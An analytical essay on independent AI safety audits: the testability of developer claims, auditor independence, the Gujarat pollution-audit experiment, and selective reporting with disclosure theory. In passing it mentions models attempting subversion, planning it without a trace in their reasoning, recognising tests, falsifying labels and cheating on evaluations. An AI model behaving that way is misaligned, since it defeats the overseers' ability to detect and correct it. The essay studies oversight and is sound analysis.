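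The claim that models did not attempt subversion during internal use is precise enough to test. An evaluator can agree with the developer on what counts as an attempt and which months the claim covers, then search the records of what the models did. A single clear case would refute the claim, but verifying it is harder. If the developer kept records of only 60% of internal use, the evaluator cannot check the rest. If models can plan subversion without leaving a trace in their written reasoning, the search might miss it even in complete records. Finding no attempts therefore supports the claim only to the extent that the search would have detected them.

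The claim about evaluations is much vaguer because it uses the words "strong" and "suggest". If a developer had made this claim about GPT-6 Astra, it could have cited the 0.17% rate of falsified labels, and Apollo could have replied that the figure was not substantial evidence. Neither would have been wrong, because the claim doesn't specify how strong an evaluation has to be. If a later test had gone badly, the developer could still have said that the evaluations as a whole suggested no such tendency.

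A more useful claim would name the tests, the model version and the budget, and commit the developer in advance to a result that would refute it. For example, a developer could claim that the model will attempt subversion in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs of a named set of tests, and that the rate will stay below that when evaluators suppress its ability to recognize tests. This is narrower than the original claim, and the evaluator would still have to argue that the tests resemble real use, but readers could tell which parts of the case rest on test results and which on argument.

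A developer that chooses its own claims can leave out the awkward ones, and an evaluator who checks only the chosen claims could issue a favourable report about a dangerous model. Apollo's list partly guards against this because it comes from the evaluator. But it covers only subversion, so a hospital would need other claims, such as ones about made-up drug doses.

### False assurance

If tests can go wrong in so many ways, publishing their results may do harm. Readers could mistake an immature audit for a mature one and rely on a model they would otherwise have treated with caution.

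Financial auditors have had this problem for decades and call it the "expectation gap". A clean opinion means that the auditor has reasonable, but not absolute, assurance that the accounts contain no serious misstatement. Many people take it to mean that the company is healthy or free of fraud. When a company collapses soon after a clean opinion, they ask what the auditors were doing. In 1993 the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided the gap into three parts. Better explanation helps only with the first, which is that the public expects things no auditor could deliver. The other two are that professional standards require less than the public could reasonably expect, and that auditors sometimes fall short of those standards.

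The gap is probably wider for AI. Few people who read that a model "passed an outside safety audit" will know that the auditor had three days, or that the tests covered sabotage and not medical advice. AI auditors also have no professional standards yet, so even a disappointed expert may be unable to cite an agreed rule that the auditor broke.

Companies can also exploit the gap. In 2022 Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, writing for the German Marshall Fund, warned of "audit washing", in which an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, gives false assurance and so helps a company continue a harmful practice. This can happen without anyone lying, for example if a developer hires a competent auditor to answer an easy question and then advertises the answer.

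The best reply is that auditors improve their methods by publishing them, with their limits, for others to criticise, which is also part of Cotra's case for open evidence. This has already happened with tests of models' ability to recognise when they are being tested. Li and colleagues built on an earlier published benchmark and found two sources of bias. The benchmark's prompts brought out the ability well in some models and poorly in others, and results also depended on which company's models had produced the examples of real use. They could correct both because the earlier researchers had published their method. OpenAI's advice on elicitation also relies on published results from AISI, METR and Apollo, including some that complicated OpenAI's own favourable findings.

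Publication also exposes weak arguments. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises Google DeepMind for calling its models safe on cyberattacks without saying what result would change that conclusion. It also criticises Anthropic for reporting that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than an older model on one group of cyber tests, without giving the scores. These were the companies' own reports, but critics can examine an outside auditor's report in the same way only if it is published.

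The reply is convincing about specialists but less so about other readers. Financial auditors have stated the limits of their work in every opinion for many years, yet the expectation gap has persisted. A hospital manager who reads only the first line of a report won't see the limits listed on page 20, and may buy the model long before specialists finish arguing about the tests.

Auditors can reduce the harm by putting the main limit in the same sentence as the finding, as Apollo Research did with Astra, so that no one can leave out the limit without cutting the sentence. They also need permission to disclose such limits. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gave it the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. Without that right, an auditor whose tests were too short or too narrow might have to let readers believe they were adequate.

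## The independence of the auditor

An auditor with good tests and permission to explain the tests' limits can still be too lenient with the developer. It may need the developer's money or goodwill, or its staff may have worked for the developer so recently that the developer's reasoning seems natural to them.

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An auditor's independence can also depend on who chose it, who can end its access, where its staff used to work or hope to work next, and how its donors made their money. Few auditors are free of all these ties. Even METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer grants it access.

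### How a tie can change a report

Honest auditors differ in how strict they are, so a developer can get a gentler report through its choice of auditor. Suppose one honest auditor passes 60% of unsafe systems and another passes 30%, while both pass safe systems equally often. If the developer picks the first, perhaps because it seems easier to work with, the likelihood ratio of a clean report is half what it would have been with the second.

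The developer may also influence what the auditor looks for. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to use. Even a good list would leave out any danger that OpenAI hasn't thought of.

Payment is the best-known problem. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Most cases are probably much less dramatic. An auditor that wants next year's contract might accept an explanation instead of asking for the records, or call a borderline problem minor. It could defend each decision, but they would all favour the client. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many AI assessors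 are small, so losing one client can hurt them badly.

Relying on a developer for access can weaken an auditor's independence just as payment can, and access is harder to replace. An auditor that refuses a developer's money can look for a donor, but only the developer can give it access to the company's unreleased models. AI companies have given METR access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An auditor might even soften a report with good intentions, if it thinks it can do more for safety by keeping its access than by publishing one harsh paragraph. Public funding doesn't solve this problem, because a government institute that needs a developer's agreement to test unreleased models can also lose access.

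Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them learned about them at the companies that build them. A former employee knows where to look for problems but may share the company's assumptions. Koivula and Tlaie add that former employees may hold shares they can't yet sell, and that an assessor may later take a job at a company they have assessed. An assessor who hopes for such a job has a reason to seem agreeable.

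The last and least direct tie between evaluators and AI companies is through shared funders and staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces money and staff among AI companies, charities and the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum. It describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Donors could influence evaluation without asking for a favourable report, because they decide which organisations grow and may prefer those that regard AI as dangerous but manageable to those that want to stop its development.

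Bak-Coleman documents connections but doesn't show that a donor changed a finding. Funding could also bias evaluators towards overstating the danger, since donors who fear a catastrophe may favour evaluators who expect one. METR's criticisms of Anthropic don't suggest that its funding has made it timid. But Bak-Coleman mainly asks whether the public has reason to accept these organisations as independent, and applies a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published every detail of a potential conflict. Many people would trust an inspection of BP or Shell less if they knew that oil investors' charities funded the inspectors.

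### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that such ties change what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, which measured its air and water pollution three times a year. Regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the results were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

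The study covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Technical staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, giving the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

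Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust and soot readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust and soot readings just below the limit, according to the checks | 19% | 14% |

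"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for dust and soot, while the checks found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

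The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Part of the average difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. If the researchers cap the highest readings, the difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

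### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Auditors' reported pollution levels jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise when it began. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories choose their auditors, an occasional check won't stop auditors from competing to be lenient, and if nobody checks the readings, a factory can bribe its assigned auditor.

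Central payment would be fairly easy to copy in AI. Random assignment would be harder, because AI has only a few experienced auditors and they specialise, whereas Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that could all take the same measurements. Apollo Research works on scheming and SecureBio on pathogens, for example, and neither can do the other's work.

The experiment's repeat checks and its pay for accuracy are the hardest parts to copy in AI audits. A second technician could return to a factory ten days later and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. Someone can also repeat an AI test if the developer has kept the model. But many of an auditor's important conclusions are judgements, such as METR's view that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate. To pay auditors for accurate judgements, the payer would have to know the right answer. The parts of the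 experiment that are easiest to copy may therefore not be the ones that made auditors honest.

The regulator in Gujarat could also impose serious penalties. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the factories had their electricity or water cut off at least once. A frontier developer that gets a bad report under a voluntary agreement risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some customers. Better incentives for AI auditors could therefore make their reports more truthful without making developers more careful.

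### Whom the developers have chosen

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Elon Musk, publicly called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have since chosen theirs.

Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff have desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices.

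Accenture has a very different relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but Accenture still has a reason to please its client. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, which would be harder if it published alarming reports about AI models. But it knows how businesses use these models, so it may notice the everyday failures that specialists in catastrophic risk ignore.

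*Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces the three assessors OpenAI has chosen besides Apollo Research. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal computations of models, will help monitor and debug training.

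Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and may still own part of it.

OpenAI's rules for the pilot cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which normally require people to wait before moving between an auditor and the company it audits. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers agree with Mowshowitz that the programme falls short of OpenAI's promise.

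OpenAI started the programme voluntarily and cannot be forced to continue it. Apollo and Transluce both have short agreements, so they may be writing their reports while OpenAI decides whether to invite them back.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

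The Accord had no deadlines until the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December and hire an external auditor to do the same. There is no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies also have January dates for control standards and board reviews.

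Each company will therefore hire its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the old system. Four weeks is little time to find one, so a company that hasn't started looking will probably hire a firm it already knows. OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of how it is meeting its commitments under the Accord.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do this work. Her question is still a good one, as the history of Gujarat's certified auditors shows.

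### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, has tried to define independence. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations, on 4 December 2025. METR's spring report on four companies was among the first to use it.

AEF-1 prohibits the developer from exercising "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator and requires the evaluator to clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest. After Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's members in November 2026, people involved in the project cited this standard in reply. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, then argued that the standard is full of loopholes.

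One question on the checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman cites three cases. An evaluator on METR's November study of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic. A contributor to METR's spring report had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies the report covered. A co-author of a Transluce report on several models, including GPT-4o, had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4o's system card. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well as the present; *PNAS*, for instance, asks about the previous 48 months.

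AEF-1 also leaves a gap around competitors' influence. It forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but an evaluator partly owned by a rival only has to disclose the stake. The disclosure rule would apply to Goodfire if Anthropic still holds shares in it, though Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the relevant recommendations.

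Bak-Coleman also objects that no specific question would reveal that an evaluator's sister owns shares in the developer, that the evaluator's donors have stakes in AI companies, or that the evaluator hopes to be invited back.

In partial defence of AEF-1, its general duty to disclose conflicts arguably already covers job offers, which are plainly relevant. METR also disclosed the job talks with Anthropic in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. But the checklist is weaker than the standard behind it, because people tend to answer only what they are asked. The Forum could fix most of this by adding questions about the past four years, job offers, relatives and donors.

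Asking auditors to disclose more won't solve the problem of future access. Almost every auditor wants to continue its work, so almost every report would contain the same disclosure, and readers couldn't use it to decide which auditor to believe.

### The five conditions

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter set out five minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among its signatories.

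1. Developers don't own or govern their evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
2. Each developer brings in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them reveal where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, with only limited redactions.
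4. Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have protection from lawsuits and a source of funding that will survive a bad report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

The first condition is stricter than AEF-1's ban on control, because a developer can influence an auditor it doesn't control. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture would break this condition if the two companies do a lot of other business together.

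But the letter doesn't stop a developer from choosing its auditor or paying it a flat fee. An auditor could meet all five conditions and still know that the developer will decide whether to hire it again. The ban on retaliation is also hard to enforce against a company that lets an agreement expire, since the company can say that it wanted a new auditor's perspective.

### Loosening the ties

Reformers have proposed four main remedies, and none of them removes every tie.

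| Remedy | What it would remove | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A pooled fund that pays auditors | Dependence on one developer's fees | The developer's control of access; its choice of auditor too, unless the fund chooses |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer's chance to pick a lenient auditor | The developer's control of access, unless it has to admit whoever comes |
| Accreditation | Auditors with serious conflicts or too little skill | Competition among accredited auditors to please developers |
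| Several auditors at once | Reliance on one auditor's judgement | Any tie that the auditors share |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditors. This seems affordable, since Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, at least four times the top of that range. Even $10 million would pay for several audits at level 2 of Brundage and colleagues' scale.

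If developers controlled the fund, they could choose lenient auditors together instead of separately. This is a risk because Koivula and Tlaie want the industry's own Frontier Model Forum to bring together the founding members and provide the first money. To guard against it, their proposal has an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and gives assessors a protected way to report interference. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly proposes a single body to handle accreditation, funding and independence.

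Donors already provide an alternative to developers' fees. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. An organisation with that much money can risk losing a developer's goodwill, but it depends on its donors instead. Koivula and Tlaie consider charitable funding too unpredictable to support the whole field.

An assigned auditor also needs a right to enter. Factories in Gujarat risked closure if they submitted no audit, yet about three in ten submitted none in a typical year, and the experiment didn't change this. They usually said the rule didn't apply to them, as New York's employers did. An AI developer under a voluntary agreement could even more easily turn away an auditor it didn't like, so assignment would probably require a law or a binding contract. A workable compromise might let the developer reject an assigned auditor only for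 a specific conflict of interest or security problem, and require it to publish the reason.

Accreditation is popular, perhaps because it requires the least of developers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the EU's AI Office held on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. But Gujarat already had accreditation when 29% of readings were false. Its audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Gujarat also had compulsory rotation, which Koivula and Tlaie recommend. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. These rules did little good while hardly anyone checked the measurements.

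Rotating auditors could also do harm in AI. METR's later reviews of Anthropic benefited from the earlier ones, because METR knew which assumptions Anthropic had dropped and which advice it hadn't followed. A new auditor would have needed months to learn this. Adding a new auditor before the old one leaves would be better.

Developers can use several auditors without creating a new institution, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. But OpenAI's four assessors mostly have different tasks, so they can't provide four opinions on the same claim. Auditors with the same donors, training and former employers may also make the same mistakes.

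Agreement between auditors is more convincing when their financial ties differ. METR relies on donors, and Accenture relies on fees. If they separately examined the same claim about a Claude model and reached the same conclusion, neither source of funding could easily explain both results, though both auditors would still have needed Anthropic to give them access.

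## Selective reporting by the auditor

Selective reporting means publishing some tests, runs or findings and omitting others in a way that changes the overall picture. An auditor with no ties to a developer can mislead readers this way even if everything it publishes is true. Developers sometimes cause selective reporting by demanding that an auditor remove material, but an auditor with full editorial control can do it too.

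### Where selection happens

An auditor makes choices that affect the overall picture at every stage, from deciding whom to examine to deciding whether to publish.

| What the auditor selects | Example |
|---|---|
| Developers | An auditor examines the three companies that invited it, and readers assume that the rest of the industry is similar |
| Tests | An auditor tests whether a model helps with hacking but not whether it encourages users' delusions |
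| Runs | A model behaves well in four attempts and deletes a database in the fifth, which the auditor discards as a technical fault |
| Findings | A report says that a model never sabotaged its task, but not that it lied about how it did the task |
| Framing | A report says that a model refused 98% of dangerous requests, not that it helped with 20 out of 1,000 |
| The report itself | An auditor finds problems, tells the developer privately and publishes nothing |

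As long as audits are voluntary, a company that expects a bad report can decline to be audited. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum therefore asks all frontier companies to admit evaluators.

The choice of tests can make an audit's results misleading even if no one intends it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that scoring answers automatically can lead evaluators to test what a machine can score easily instead of what they want to know. For example, a program can check whether a model found a password, but a person has to judge whether it gave a lonely teenager bad advice.

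Even an auditor that keeps every run has to decide how to combine them. If a model completes a task in one of five attempts, its success rate is 20% if the auditor averages the attempts and 100% if the auditor counts only the best one. Someone worried about attackers might prefer the second figure, since an attacker may need to succeed only once. An auditor can avoid choosing by publishing both figures, much as METR published results for different ways of counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

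### Editing and concealment

Every auditor leaves most of its work out of the report. Staff write prompts that turn out to be ambiguous, repeat runs after a server fails, and look into suspicions that come to nothing. Including all of this would make the report unreadable, so omission isn't a fault in itself. An omission is selective if knowing about it would change a reader's conclusion about the model. It is also deliberate if the auditor knows this when leaving the material out.

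An auditor can report results selectively without meaning to mislead, and outsiders can rarely see its motives. Suppose a model does badly on a test. The auditor checks the scoring program, finds an error and properly drops the result. If the model had done well, the auditor might never have checked. Each decision would be reasonable, but over many tests the auditor would remove errors that made the model look worse and keep errors that made it look better. To avoid this, the auditor could decide before the test what would make a run invalid, or check good and bad results equally carefully.

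An auditor may also prefer bad news. A report that a model threatened its users will get more attention than a report that it behaved normally, and attention helps an auditor raise money. Such an auditor might try fifty scenarios, publish the one in which the model did something frightening, and not mention the other forty-nine. Readers who expect auditors to flatter developers won't watch for this.

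### Five tests and one reported pass

In the earlier example, safe systems passed 90% of the time and unsafe ones 30%, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of 3 and raised a reader's confidence from 50% to 75%. Suppose the auditor instead runs five such tests, whose errors are unrelated, and publishes only a pass. An unsafe system fails each test 70% of the time, so it fails all five about 17% of the time (0.7⁵) and passes at least one about 83% of the time. A safe system almost always passes at least one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 100/83, or 1.2, and a reader who knew about this selection would move only from 50% to 55%.

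| Tests run | Unsafe systems with at least one pass | Likelihood ratio | Reader who started at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 51% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 3 | 66% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 83% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 10 | 97% | 1.03 | 51% |

A reader who doesn't know about the other four tests will be 75% confident that the system is safe, but should be only about 55% confident. If the auditor audits 200 systems this way, half of them safe, it will publish 183 favourable reports, 83 of them about unsafe systems.

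The full results would have been much more informative. Five passes out of five would raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 99.6%, while one pass and four failures would lower it to about 0.1%. An auditor who publishes a single pass could have obtained either set of results.

Selection has less effect if the tests have the same flaws. An unsafe system that fails one test will then usually fail the others too, so the auditor is less likely to find a test it passes by chance, and the likelihood ratio will be between 1.2 and 3.

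The same arithmetic applies to an auditor who looks for bad news. A safe system fails any one test only 10% of the time, but it fails at least one of five 41% of the time. If the auditor picked a failure out of five tests, it should therefore lower a reader's confidence that the system is safe from 50% to 29%, whereas an unselected failure would lower it to 12.5%. But selection hardly matters if a test can't give a false alarm, as when a model actually breaks into a network.

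### Why silence can survive

Auditors would gain nothing by leaving out results if readers were suspicious enough of the gaps. In 1981, two economists worked out when buyers' suspicion forces a seller to disclose everything.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. The seller can stay silent or be vague but can't lie. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer will conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said that there were at least three. The seller therefore does best to give the exact number.

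Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains the process with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would look better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, which gives more of them a reason to reveal theirs. This continues until nobody gains by staying silent.

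Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who holds many pieces of data about a product, but noted that it depends on an extreme assumption. The buyer must be able to verify both the data and the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". Readers of an AI audit usually can't verify that the auditor has reported everything.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst of those reported. An auditor who summarises forty tests on one page can also select the most favourable results, and few people read a summary as suspiciously as Milgrom's buyer would.

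Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) explained why company managers might withhold even information that would be of no use to competitors. As Smith presents the theory, investors don't know whether a manager has any information, so they can't tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news. Jung and Kwon developed this model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) and concluded that managers would disclose only part of what they know.

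The model can be applied to an auditor who wants readers to think as well of a model as possible, perhaps to keep its access to the developer. Suppose the model is equally likely to get any safety score from 0 to 100. Readers think there is a probability *p* that the auditor has no score, because it never ran the test or didn't finish it. The auditor will publish a score only if it is higher than what readers would guess from silence. If readers understand this and guess accordingly, the auditor hides every score below

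100 × √*p* ÷ (1 + √*p*)

| Readers' estimate of the chance that the auditor has no score | Scores the auditor hides |
|---|---|
| 90% | Below 49 |
| 50% | Below 41 |
| 10% | Below 24 |
| 1% | Below 9 |
| 0% | None |

As readers become more certain that a score exists, the auditor can hide fewer scores. But even if readers are 99% sure, the auditor can still hide the lowest 9% of scores, which may belong to the most dangerous models.

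An auditor may also withhold a result that everybody knows it has if publishing would take, say, a month of writing or a long argument with the developer's lawyers. Smith describes models in which disclosure has a fixed cost. With the same range of scores, an auditor for whom publishing is as bad as losing 10 points would hide every score below 20.

Inconclusive tests can also help an auditor hide failures. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test of a product occasionally produces no clear result. The seller announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. AI safety tests are often inconclusive, so an auditor could easily do the same.

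Real readers are less suspicious than these theories assume. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the players who had to guess the information were not sceptical enough when it was withheld, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. Auditors could therefore probably hide more than the table suggests.

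The theories also assume that readers know what the silent party wants, as buyers know that a seller always wants a higher price. Readers of an AI audit may not know whether the auditor would rather please a developer or alarm its own donors. If they don't, they can't tell whether a missing result was probably good or bad, so being suspicious doesn't help them much.

### What drug trials left out

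Researchers have been able to count the antidepressant trial results missing from medical journals because a company seeking approval for a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files with the journals for 74 trials of 12 drugs, involving 12,564 patients.

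| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Journal agreed with the FDA | Journal made the trial look positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all 51 published antidepressant trials would have thought 94% of them were positive. The FDA judged only 51% of the full set of 74 trials positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. Much of the distortion came from 22 unpublished negative trials, but journals published another 11 with a positive slant. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

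In an update under the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals now reported 47% of negative trials in line with the FDA's judgement, up from 11%, and exaggerated the drugs' benefit by about half as much as before. But the FDA had seven trials of one drug, vilazodone, and journals had published the two positive ones and none of the five negative ones.

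Researchers could discover this only because the FDA had a complete list of trials. Nobody has such a list for AI safety audits, so nobody can calculate what share of the audits with bad results went unpublished.

In 2000, the US government opened a public register of clinical trials, where researchers have to name the main outcome they will measure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large, government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 did.

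All the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were. Registration could explain the change because it stops researchers from measuring many outcomes and then choosing the most successful one as the main outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without registration, many of those researchers might have presented that benefit as the main result.

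Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the change. They ruled out some other explanations, such as a change in how often researchers compared drugs with placebos, which was about the same in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the funding agency had become more involved in designing trials. Because registration began for every trial at once, the study can't separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000.

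Other studies differ on how much registration helps. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* examined 486 trials and found favourable results in 89% of the unregistered ones that tested for an effect, compared with 64% of the registered ones. But only 35 of those trials were unregistered, and the rate was also 64% among trials registered before anyone measured the main outcome. If registration worked by holding researchers to a plan, early registration should have made more difference. The gap may instead exist because careful researchers are more likely to register. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug.

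The evidence that people report results selectively is therefore much stronger than the evidence that registration prevents it. Registration at least lets outsiders see that a trial took place, so they can catch a company that never publishes the results.

### Private tests on a leaderboard

In the best-documented case of selective reporting in AI, developers did the selecting, and the results measured how much users liked a model's answers, not its safety. On the website Chatbot Arena, users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model.

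*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model before publishing a score for one of them. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Scores depend partly on which users happen to vote, so the highest of 27 scores is probably too high. Milgrom's paper describes the same effect in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

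Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the findings. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it argued that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was only noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the main criticism, because a developer who picks the highest score is exploiting that noise. If each score has a margin of error of about 20 points, the best of 27 identical copies will on average score about 20 points too high.

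LMArena is more convincing about the size of the effect. It estimates that a developer who tests 50 versions, with 3,000 votes, gains about 11 points, and that the advantage disappears as new users vote. It also objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. Singh and colleagues also give inconsistent figures from their simulations, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Several of them disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

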